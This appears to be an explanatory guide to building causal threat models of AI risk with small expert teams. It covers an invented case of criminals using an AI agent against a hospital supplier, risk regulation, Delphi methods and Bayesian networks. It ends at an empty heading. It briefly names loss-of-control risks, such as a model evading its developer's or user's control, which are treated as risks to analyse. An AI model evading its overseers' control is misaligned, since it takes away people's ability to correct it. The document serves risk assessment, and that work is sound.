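# Building shared causal threat models of AI risk with small expert teams

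## What a causal threat model is and where its methods come from

A causal threat model describes, step by step, how an AI system could contribute to a serious harm and what would have to be true at each step. Analysts build such models to compare dangers, find the step at which a safeguard would do the most good, and judge whether a system is too risky to release. The work suits a small group drawn from several fields because people who understand AI systems seldom also study criminals or run defences.

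In general use, a threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. In a causal threat model, each step must help bring about the next, not merely precede it.

An invented case shows the parts of a causal threat model. Criminal groups gain reliable use of a capable AI agent, a program that can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An intrusion reaches a supplier that many hospitals share, and defenders fail to contain it in time. Losses exceed $1 billion within a year.

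A team can draw these four steps as a causal diagram, in which boxes stand for events or conditions and arrows for direct causal influence. Each arrow, present or missing, is a claim that someone can dispute. If the team draws an arrow from the criminals' agent to the intrusion, it claims that such intrusions would be rarer if the criminals lost the agent. If it draws no arrow from the agent to the defenders' failure, it assumes that an intruder with an AI agent is no harder to contain than one without, which a security specialist on the team may well dispute.

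A pathway is one chain of steps through the diagram, from a source of risk to a harm. The hospital case has a single pathway so far, but the same losses could happen in other ways. For example, a dishonest employee of the supplier might let the intruders in, with no AI involved.

Teams borrow structured analytic techniques to check one another's reasoning as they build the diagram. These are fixed written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. In a key-assumptions check, for instance, the team lists the assumptions behind its judgement (say, that hospitals cannot quickly switch to another supplier) and asks how well supported each one is and what follows if it is false.

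Writers on AI risk differ in how they use the terms "risk modeling" and "threat modeling". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. It uses "threat modeling" only for cases with an adversary who intends the harm. Other writers use the two terms interchangeably, so a threat model can also describe harms that nobody intends, such as a developer losing control of a model.

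### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

AI developers routinely measure what their models can do by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and reporting the scores. In late 2025, Touzet and colleagues surveyed published attempts to estimate AI risk and found that most went little further than this. They object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood, which no benchmark produces.

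In the hospital case, suppose an agent scores very well at finding flaws in software. The score is evidence of how useful the agent would be to an intruder, but it doesn't show whether criminal groups can get the agent, whether its developer's safeguards would stop them, or whether they would bother with a hospital supplier when they could make money more easily elsewhere. It also doesn't show how the supplier has arranged its network or how soon its staff would notice an intruder. Two countries could face the same agent and suffer very different losses because all the hospitals in one of them depend on one company. A small gain in ability can also matter a great deal if it lets attackers complete the one step that had been stopping them.

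Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also distinguish capabilities, which are sources of risk, from the risk itself, which arises from how the model, attacker and target interact. They describe several ways AI can give attackers uplift, meaning an increase in their chance of success or in the scale of their attacks. AI may make a single step of an attack more likely to work, let the same people attempt more attacks in a month, let less skilled people attempt them, or help coordinate the stages. A score on isolated tasks is mainly evidence of the chance that one step succeeds. The mix of these effects also differs between scenarios, so there is no fixed rate for converting scores into harm, and an analyst who ignores the interactions may overestimate the risk as easily as underestimate it.

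Benchmarks are flawed even as measures of capability. One score may combine several abilities, and a test cannot distinguish between new models if they all score nearly perfectly. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful as signs that a capability exists, and a threat model can make use of such signs. If a pathway depends on a task that a model cannot do, even after testers tried hard to get it to succeed, that pathway is closed for now. Every other step in the pathway is still open to debate if the model can do the task.

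### From reactor accidents to AI

The practice of breaking a catastrophe into steps comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents in nuclear power plants. It broke each complex failure into smaller, observable events, assigned each event a probability, and combined the probabilities using tree-shaped logic diagrams to get a figure for the whole failure. Some diagrams worked backwards from the accident to its possible causes, and others worked forwards from a first fault to its possible outcomes. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of these methods and name it as an inspiration for their own work. The aerospace and chemical industries developed the methods further, and regulators wrote them into their rules.

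In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published a definition of risk from the same tradition, and it is still in use. It has three parts: a scenario describing what can happen, the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequences. The hospital case fits this pattern well enough. The intrusion corresponds to the first fault, the defenders' response to the safety system, and the losses to the consequences.

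Classical risk assessment fits AI poorly in other respects. It assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. That is reasonable for a reactor, whose designers know its components. But developers train a large language model on data instead of assembling it from parts they understand, and people then use it for purposes the developers never listed. Criminals add a further difficulty because, unlike mechanical parts, they look for ways round new defences.

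Engineers have begun to adapt their methods. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework, by their co-author Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others, that still traces pathways but does not use failure rates from historical records. Assessors place each risk in a broad band and record the assumptions and uncertainties behind that choice.

### From intelligence failures to written procedures

Intelligence analysts have long had to deal with opponents who hide, evidence that may be false, and colleagues who settle on an answer too early, problems that reactor engineers could mostly ignore. Richards Heuer did the most to turn the analysts' experience into procedures. He spent 24 years in CIA operations before moving to analysis in 1975. A few years later he came across research on errors of judgement by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and began applying it to the agency's work.

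Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) is about how human thought, in the words of its foreword, "builds its own models through which we process information". Everyone therefore starts with a model, usually an unexamined one. Heuer held that the mind copes badly with uncertainty and that knowing about one's biases does little to cure them. He therefore wanted analysts to follow a procedure of writing out their assumptions and chains of inference so that others could challenge them. The best-known procedure of this kind is his analysis of competing hypotheses, a table that scores each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. According to the foreword, many CIA officers tend to be sceptical of treatises on how analysts know what they know.

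Two intelligence failures made the procedures official. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which, according to the study *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, requires analysts to use structured techniques. The agencies had also wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and they used the techniques more after that error came to light. According to a 2016 RAND Corporation review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, the Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four of the techniques, and the Marine Corps had worked with RAND on a set of 28 methods for tactical use.

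The same review shows how little these techniques had been tested. In interviews in 2014, Artner and colleagues found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis. The case for them rested largely on what Heuer and a later co-author, Randolph Pherson, called face validity, meaning that a technique targets a known error in human thinking and appears to work. In a small pilot sample of intelligence papers, those that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate.

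Jackson and colleagues trace AI risk modelling to five research traditions: engineering risk assessment, writing on catastrophic AI risk, the measurement of cybersecurity risk, the mathematics of causal inference, and the study of thresholds for intolerable risk. They do not list intelligence analysis, although a team working on the hospital case faces similar problems. It has to consider an adversary, probably has some evidence it cannot check, and must reach a joint view without persuading itself of something the evidence doesn't support. The National Academies note in a 2011 volume on intelligence analysis that structured methods are also meant to improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind a judgement, and a mixed group of experts needs help with both.

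### Why governments and developers want these models now

Legislators who regulate AI early may lock in bad rules, but harm may occur if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law. One response, adopted in recent European and US rules, is to make the companies produce the evidence.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to a sequence of tasks for each serious risk: developing scenarios, gathering information, testing the AI model, modelling the risk, and estimating its probability and severity. For the risk modelling, Measure 3.3 requires signatories to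 build on their scenarios, take account of the information they have gathered, and use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods".

The chapter's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. It notes that many people call this threat modelling, a term the chapter avoids because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The glossary defines "state of the art" much more loosely, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and the chapter names no modelling method that would qualify. Its rules for the estimates are just as loose, allowing a company to report a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

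On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation.

California instead wrote the harm into the law. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 1, 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain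 serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

These details matter when drawing a diagram. The hospital case has the same dollar figure as the statute but would not automatically meet the definition. The clause on cyberattacks might not cover a gang that closely steers its AI agent, and a year's losses spread over several incidents would not count as a single incident.

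SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Like the European Code, SB 53 does not prescribe a modelling method.

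Both texts also rely on model capabilities for decisions. Under the European Code, companies normally sort models into risk tiers defined by capabilities, to which they may add estimates of risk. California's thresholds concern whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A company needs a threat model to argue how its test scores relate to the harm that legislators care about.

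### The workshop of 22 experts

The paper by Jackson and colleagues, published in September 2026, came out of a workshop on how well anyone can yet make that argument. The organisers brought together 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. The paper covers catastrophic misuse, specifically AI-enabled cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with part of the problem of losing control of AI systems. It leaves out risks such as job losses and algorithmic bias.

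The paper compares two leading proposals. Malcolm Murray and colleagues start from representative attack scenarios, set a baseline from historical data, and then ask experts how much AI would change each number. A second group, which includes Krystal Jackson, focuses less on the details of any one attack. They use a Bayesian network to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. A Bayesian network is a causal diagram without loops in which each box has probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it.

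Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the state of the art, or on which type of diagram suits which class of AI risk. Experts also disagree about how much detail a model needs, and many at the workshop doubted that the available data could support elaborate models. They did not settle how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has never happened. They came closer to agreeing that the field should expect to use several models side by side, since different decisions require different models, and that teams should revise a model when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule.

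The paper merges what participants said with its authors' later analysis, so its reports of "broad agreement" indicate only roughly how many people held a view. Its claim that there is no settled method is more reliable, because Murray and Jackson are both among the authors and each had their own proposal to promote. Without a standard procedure to copy, a developer that has promised the European Commission "state-of-the-art" risk modelling must choose a method and defend the choice.

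## Setting the question and choosing the team

A team usually starts from a worry, such as "AI will make attacks on hospitals worse", which is too vague to model. Before drawing anything, the members have to agree on the harm, how large it must be to count, the period, the AI systems covered, and the decision the result will inform.

In the hospital case, the question might become: if the developer releases this agent in January, how likely is it that criminal groups using it will cause more than $1 billion in losses by the end of the year, through a supplier that many hospitals share? Each phrase specifies something the team would otherwise argue about halfway through the work.

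### From a worry to a question

A threshold of $1 billion in losses is ambiguous unless the question specifies whose losses count and which kinds, such as ransoms, repairs or cancelled operations. Two experts who count losses differently will give different probabilities even if they agree about everything the criminals would do.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran into a larger version of this problem when they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on one severity scale. They had first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. A trial with six experts showed that this was too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below it at $100 million to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. A team that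 models a single harm can avoid most of this trouble by choosing one unit and checking the threshold against the losses in an ordinary year.

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period. They thought a shorter one would tie the experts too closely to current AI capabilities, and that 10 or 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful. A team advising on a release can choose its period more simply, by how long the decision will stand before someone reviews it.

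The team must also say which AI it means. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system, including the model's tools and surrounding software, because attackers would use all of it. The question should also state what the team is comparing the release with. If criminals could get an equally good agent elsewhere, withholding this one would prevent few attacks.

Assumptions about defences need the same care. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for ratings under two scenarios, one in which nobody adds AI-specific safeguards and one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A small team can reduce this ambiguity by listing the defences it assumes.

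*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends short definitions and balanced questions, without emotive terms or irrelevant information. Rowe and Wright also see value in an open first round, in which the experts say which issues matter, because otherwise the experts may have to answer questions they consider incomplete. Experimenters have almost always skipped that round, so its benefit is largely untested.

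### Crossing a threshold or choosing a safeguard

A regulator might ask the hospital team whether releasing the agent pushes the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss above some limit. A health ministry might ask which safeguard would help more, stricter checks on who can use the agent or a second supplier that hospitals could switch to. Jackson and colleagues argue that these questions require different models, and that using one model for both could distort the answers.

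For the regulator, the main danger is leaving out pathways. Suppose the limit is 1% a year for all AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, and the team estimates the shared-supplier pathway at 0.6%. The team can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, because pathways it never drew could easily add another 0.5%. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds because they cover only some possible scenarios. A threshold decision may therefore need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

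The ministry can tolerate more error about how large the expected losses are than about which measure would prevent more of them. The team might be wrong about the total by a factor of ten and still be right that a second supplier would prevent more losses than stricter checks.

The ministry needs a model that is accurate about causes. In a simple chain, the probability of the harm is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before it. Halving the probability of any one step halves the probability of the harm, so the chain alone gives no reason to prefer one safeguard to another. The choice depends on how much each safeguard would lower the probability of its step, and on whether criminals would respond by switching to another agent or target. A team working for the ministry should spend its time on those details, while a team working for the regulator should spend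 more of its time looking for missing pathways.

### Who belongs on the team

To understand the harm, the hospital team needs someone who has dealt with intrusions and someone who knows how hospitals cope when their systems fail. It also needs someone who has tested AI agents, and someone trained in causal modelling who can turn the others' claims into a diagram and notice when two things tend to happen together without one causing the other.

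The workshop participants thought that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of the domain and a good understanding of AI, and that few experts have both. A team can combine the two by pairing a domain expert with an AI specialist. For example, a security specialist knows how long human criminals take at each stage of an intrusion, and an AI specialist can say which of those hours an AI agent would save.

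Expertise in one step doesn't carry over well to another. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment by Jolson and Rossow in which staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated quantities over several rounds, seeing the group's answers between rounds. The panels became more accurate on questions from their own fields and less accurate on others. Wider research cited by Rowe and Wright suggests that experts are better at judging the present than at predicting change, so estimates of what criminals will do next year call for caution.

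The evidence doesn't establish an ideal team size. Rowe and Wright suggest five to 20 experts from varied backgrounds but call the best number uncertain. Two older experiments compared groups of three to 11 people and found no consistent effect of size on accuracy. Both were too small to settle the question, and one had only a single group of each size.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, used simulated groups to test the effect of group size, because they calculated that comparing real groups of five and nine would take 840 people. Thirty people first answered ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future and gave their reasons. Another 252 people then answered the same questions. After each question, they read between six and 18 of the earlier answers, with reasons, and could revise their own. The researchers chose the earlier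 answers so that two-thirds always disagreed with the participant's.

Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, and neither the size of the group nor the variety of reasons had a detectable effect on accuracy. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. The participants were recruited from an online platform, and the analysis counted only switches between yes and no, so it would have missed smaller shifts that matter, such as an expert moving from 5% to 10%. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a team will correct its mistakes just by having more members read one another's views.

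*Delphi with feedback of rationales* (Belton, Wright and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that exchanging written reasons in groups of up to 19 overloads or demotivates participants. But when analysts weigh evidence separately, averaging the judgments of two or three brings most of the gain in accuracy. The better reason to add a member is to cover a step in the pathway that nobody on the team knows enough about. For the hospital case, that probably means a team of five to eight people.

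One team member should be a facilitator, who collects written answers, shares them with the group, and decides when another round is no longer worthwhile. Jackson and colleagues say that experts' judgements typically need a structured setting and an experienced facilitator. It helps if the facilitator gives no estimates, because whoever summarises the answers can easily favour their own.

Another member should be assigned to argue against whatever view the group is settling on and ask what would make it wrong. The role leaves that person free to disagree, but it doesn't give them any new knowledge. The hospital team should therefore also recruit someone who sincerely doubts the pathway, such as an investigator who thinks criminal groups already manage perfectly well without AI.

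### Delphi processes and open discussion

If the team members simply meet and talk, their later estimates tend to move towards the first number anyone mentions, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In their review of earlier research, Bolger and colleagues list other problems. Groups may follow their most dominant or dogmatic members instead of the most knowledgeable, and may care more about staying united than about being right. They also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so the one person who has seen a hospital run on paper records for three days may never mention it.

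Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi process in the 1950s to keep the benefits of a group without these problems. Experts answer alone, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, then revise their own. After the last round, the facilitator takes the mean or median as the group's judgement. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague and easier to change one's mind without losing face.

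Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi groups with ordinary meetings. Delphi was more accurate in five, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. Against the plain average of answers from people who never interacted, it was more accurate in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. These counts don't show how large the advantage was. Many of the experiments used students, general-knowledge questions and simplified procedures, and Rowe and Wright concede that the studies may have tested different techniques under one name.

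They are more specific about what the experts should see between rounds. In their own 1996 experiment, some participants saw the group's average, some saw other people's reasons, and some saw nothing before answering again. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. A team building a threat model can also add the reasons directly to its diagram, since each is a claim about some step.

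Three rounds are generally enough. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it improved until the fourth. Participants also tend to drop out as the rounds go on. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus when experts have good grounds for their different answers.

Talking can also make a group more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. According to Delaware Public Media, groups most often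 reported sharing arguments and reasoning together, and less often reported following their most confident member. These were trivia questions with known answers, though, and the participants were strangers with no careers at stake, so they had little reason to defer to one another.

Some procedures combine both methods by having members write down estimates, discuss them, and then write down final estimates in private. Rowe and Wright found several studies that showed no difference between this approach and Delphi, some in which this approach did better, and one in which Delphi did better.

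The combined procedure is probably better for a small team. Anonymity is weak among six people, who will easily recognise which reasons came from the hospital manager. They also need to talk to discover that they mean different things by "contain". But they should write down their first answers before anyone speaks. These answers can be numbers or sketches of the diagram.

### What a panel of 272 experts can and cannot show

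The survey by Saeri and colleagues, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a Delphi process on a much larger scale. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the later rounds, they saw how others had answered, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

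On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody adds safeguards. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

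These figures are specialists' beliefs, and they may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. A large panel doesn't remove this bias if all its members joined for similar reasons. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The ratings also contain little information about causes. Two experts may both have answered 20% for weapons and cyberattacks, one thinking of an engineered virus and the other of an attack on power grids, and the average doesn't show this difference. The category ranges from governments' autonomous weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly also count under dangerous capabilities.

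The drop from 21% to 12% also doesn't show which safeguard would work. The researchers did not ask the experts to compare safeguards, and they note that the highest risks may have fallen furthest simply because they had the most room to fall. The figures don't cover the hospital case, because a $1 billion loss is only "severe" on the researchers' scale.

Six experts meeting in person can question one another until they discover they had different intrusions in mind. But they can't show how widely other experts share their view, and replacing two of them might change the answer. A larger panel is better suited to first deciding which risks deserve a causal model, and its members' written comments could also suggest pathways the small team has missed.

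### Conflicts of interest

A developer's own staff often know things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as how often a safeguard fails or what usage records show about criminals. They also have reasons to prefer a low estimate. In the MIT study, nine of the panellists worked for companies building the most advanced AI, about 4% of those who named their type of employer. The researchers collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, so those nine could hardly have moved most of the averages. In a team of six, one developer employee provides a sixth of the estimates, and the other members may soften their criticism in that person's presence.

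Interests can also push estimates upwards. A consultant who sells security services to hospitals may profit from an alarming figure, and so may a researcher whose funding depends on the danger being taken seriously. The team should publish its members' interests alongside the model, whether those interests favour high or low estimates.

The team would lose too much information if it excluded the developer's staff altogether. A reasonable compromise is to let them supply records, answer questions and correct factual errors, but not choose the threshold or contribute to the final estimates.

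The same problem arises between organisations. The workshop participants agreed that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend these using independent information. The company that has the data would then do most of the work, and someone else would decide whether the result is believable. Jackson and colleagues also want research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

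Separating builders from auditors requires two sets of experts in a field where even one is hard to find, and many of the best-qualified people have probably worked for a developer already. A company may also hesitate to show an outsider a danger it has not yet fixed, for fear of lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose such risks in good faith.

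## Drawing the causal diagram alone, then together

Once the team has agreed on its question, each member draws their own causal diagram before seeing anyone else's, so that the first sketch doesn't anchor the rest. Separate drafts also show when two people are imagining different attacks, which a shared drawing can hide.

### Working backward and forward

Each member first writes the harm at the right-hand edge of the page, in the words the team agreed on. In the hospital case this is box D, losses above $1 billion within a year. The member then works backward, asking what could cause the event in each box. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend a simple version called the fishbone method, in which analysts trace a risk to its sources by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?"

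Working back from D leads to defenders who fail to contain an intrusion (C), then to the intrusion at the shared supplier (B), then to criminals with a capable AI agent (A). It also leads to causes that involve no AI, such as the dishonest employee or a faulty software update. These belong in the first draft, even if the team later removes them, so that the team remembers how much of the harm could happen without AI.

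The member then starts again from the AI system and works forward, asking what people could do with it that they couldn't do before. This can reveal influences that the member missed when working backward. For example, someone who thinks only about how attacks succeed may overlook that the supplier's own staff could use the same agent to find and fix flaws, which would make an intrusion less likely.

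Neither search has a natural end, since every cause has causes of its own. In *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) pass on modellers' usual advice to begin with a small diagram around the outcome of interest and add a few factors at a time. A team advising on a release can stop tracing causes back once another box could not change its advice, so it doesn't need to explain, for example, why criminals want money.

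### Boxes that someone could check

Each box should describe an event specific enough that a stranger with access to all the records could say at the end of the year whether it happened. "Criminal groups gain reliable use of a capable AI agent" fails this test because people could disagree about how many groups are enough and what counts as reliable. A better version might be "at least two criminal groups have had working access to this agent for three months". The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but members who disagree about the box will be disagreeing about the same event.

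Box C needs the most careful definition. If "in time" means "before losses reach $1 billion", then C and D are nearly the same event, and the arrow between them reflects how C was defined rather than a cause. The team should define C without referring to losses, for example as the supplier taking more than three days to shut the intruders out.

C also can't happen without B, since there would be no intrusion to contain. Mascaro's team warn against including boxes that are connected by definition, because such a connection may behave differently from a causal one when someone intervenes. They made an exception for two overlapping lung conditions because their doctors treated the two differently. The hospital team has a similar reason to keep both B and C, since different people work on preventing intrusions and on containing them. It should note that C requires B by definition, so that nobody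 later mistakes this for a finding.

Most boxes can be yes-or-no events. This loses some detail, since a half-contained intrusion has to count as either contained or not contained, but extra levels make the diagram harder to use. Mascaro and colleagues gave low blood oxygen three levels in one of their models because the model's conclusions were particularly sensitive to it, and gave some other conditions only two.

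### Testing the arrows

To test an arrow, a member imagines removing the cause while leaving everything else unchanged, and asks whether the effect would become less likely. For example, if the criminals lost their agent but kept their skills, money and motives, would fewer intrusions reach the supplier? If so, the arrow from A to B stays.

The groups that obtain agents may be the richest and most skilled, and might break in more often even without them. Observing that groups with agents break in more often therefore isn't enough to show that the agents are the cause.

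An arrow also has to show a direct influence, one that doesn't pass entirely through another box on the page. In the COVID-19 workshops, Mascaro and colleagues usually took one variable at a time and asked the doctors for its direct causes and direct effects. Whenever someone inserted a new variable between two others, the researchers asked whether it replaced the existing arrow or some direct influence remained.

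Members should check the pairs of boxes with no arrow between them as carefully as they check the arrows. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out even a tiny direct influence.

Finally, each member looks for common causes, which can make two variables rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. If ransom payments went up, criminal groups could afford more agents and would have more reason to attack, so agents and intrusions would both become more common even if the agents were useless. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) note in *BARD* that people often take a correlation for direct causation when a hidden common cause is the more likely explanation. The member adds a box for the common cause, with an arrow to each of its effects, even if nobody can measure that cause.

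AI capabilities can be a common cause too. In their paper on the 2026 workshop, Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Most current risk models still treat such quantities as independent, partly because accounting for correlations takes a lot of work. Five quantities have ten possible pairwise correlations, and ten quantities have 45.

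### The arrow from A to C

Applied to the hospital case, these tests give a diagram with four arrows:

```
A ───→ B ───→ C ───→ D
│             ↑
└─────────────┘
```

The agent makes an intrusion more likely (A to B). Defenders may fail to contain the intrusion (B to C), and that failure makes losses above $1 billion more likely (C to D). The agent also makes containment harder (A to C), because intruders with an agent may work faster than defenders can respond.

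People can easily miss the arrow from A to C because they tend to tell the case as a story in which criminals get an agent, break in, and then face the defenders. In that story, the agent seems to matter only until the criminals are inside. Divided expertise makes the arrow even easier to miss. An AI specialist may think mostly about whether the agent can get in, and a hospital manager about how staff would respond, so neither considers how the agent affects the response. The team can find the arrow with the removal test, by asking whether the defenders would be better off if the intruders lost their agent after breaking in. If so, A influences C directly as well as through B.

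Leaving out the arrow from A to C can change the result considerably. Suppose the agent doubles both the chance of an intrusion and the chance that defenders fail to contain one. An uncontained intrusion then becomes four times as likely, but a diagram without the arrow would show it as only twice as likely. The arrow also affects the choice of safeguard. In a simple chain, keeping the agent from criminals only makes intrusions rarer, but here it also makes them easier to contain.

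The diagram has no arrow from B to D, so the team is assuming that an intrusion contained in time has no effect on whether losses pass $1 billion. It also has no arrow from A to D, so the team is assuming that once containment has failed, the agent has no further effect on the losses. A member might object that criminals could use the agent to extort hundreds of hospitals at once. If the others agree, they should add an arrow from A to D.

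### Four kinds of diagram

The hospital diagram can become a Bayesian network, but engineers and analysts also use other kinds of diagram. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees and event trees. Causal loop diagrams come from the study of systems that change over time, such as firms and ecosystems.

| Diagram | How it works | What it shows well | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Starts from a failure and works backward through "and" and "or" gates | Which combinations of faults are enough to cause the failure | The order of events, and causes that only make a fault more likely |
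| Event tree | Starts from a first event and branches forward as each safeguard works or fails | The different ways one event could end | Why the first event happened, and causes that several branches share |
| Bayesian network | Gives each box probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it | Common causes, and how new evidence changes the other probabilities | Feedback, and usually timing |
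| Causal loop diagram | Marks each arrow plus or minus and allows arrows to form circles | How a change can reinforce or counteract itself | How likely anything is, and how large or fast the effects are |

A fault tree for the hospital case might show that the loss requires both an intrusion and a failure to contain it, and that the intrusion requires either an AI agent or a dishonest employee. This structure suits a machine whose parts either work or break better than it suits the agent, which makes an intrusion more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. An event tree could start with the intrusion and branch on whether staff notice it, whether they isolate the affected systems, and whether hospitals can keep working on paper.

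Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own to give much insight into catastrophic AI risk, which involves economic and political factors as well as failing components. They still think variations of both could be very useful. Either kind of tree can be a good way to work out one part of a larger diagram.

A Bayesian network handles partial influence better, and people can also use it to reason from effects back to causes. Nicholson and colleagues use an invented example of a swimmer who has a drug test. About 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test is positive for 2% of honest athletes and negative for 5% of cheats. The probability that the swimmer cheated is 32% after one positive result and 96% after a second. Then her doctor confirms that she takes a rare medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%. People find this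 last adjustment, known as explaining away, hard to make in their heads. The hospital team would have to make the same kind of adjustment if investigators learned that a dishonest employee had let the intruders in, since that would make it less likely that an AI agent was responsible.

The network can do this because it splits one large question into smaller ones. For the hospital diagram, the probability of any combination of the four events is

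P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given C).

The team has to supply one probability for A, two for B (with and without the agent), four for C and two for D. Since C is impossible without B, two of C's four probabilities are zero, which leaves seven to estimate.

This calculation works only if the arrows never form a circle. If the criminals spend their ransoms on better agents, the diagram needs an arrow from D back to A. The probability of A would then depend on D, which depends on C, which depends on A, so the calculation would have no starting point. Defenders create similar loops when they respond to attacks by improving their security.

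A team can keep the feedback by repeating the boxes for each period, so that losses in one year affect the agents criminals have in the next. Modellers call this a dynamic Bayesian network, and it needs many more estimates than a static one. Jackson and colleagues mention that a team could instead keep the network static and revise it often. For a question about a single year, the hospital team can probably leave the loop out and say so. Members who suspect that feedback matters should sketch a causal loop diagram first, because otherwise the team may never learn what the network omits.

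Bayesian networks also become unwieldy when a box has many causes, because each yes-or-no cause doubles the number of combinations that need a probability. Three causes give eight combinations, six give 64, and ten give 1,024, far more than any expert could think about carefully. The team can reduce this number by grouping causes. If six causes act through two intermediate boxes, three through each, the team needs only 20 probabilities (eight for each intermediate box and four for the final one). But this assumes that the six causes affect the final box only through the intermediate ones, the same kind of assumption that hid the arrow from A to C.

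### A Bayesian network for AI-enabled phishing

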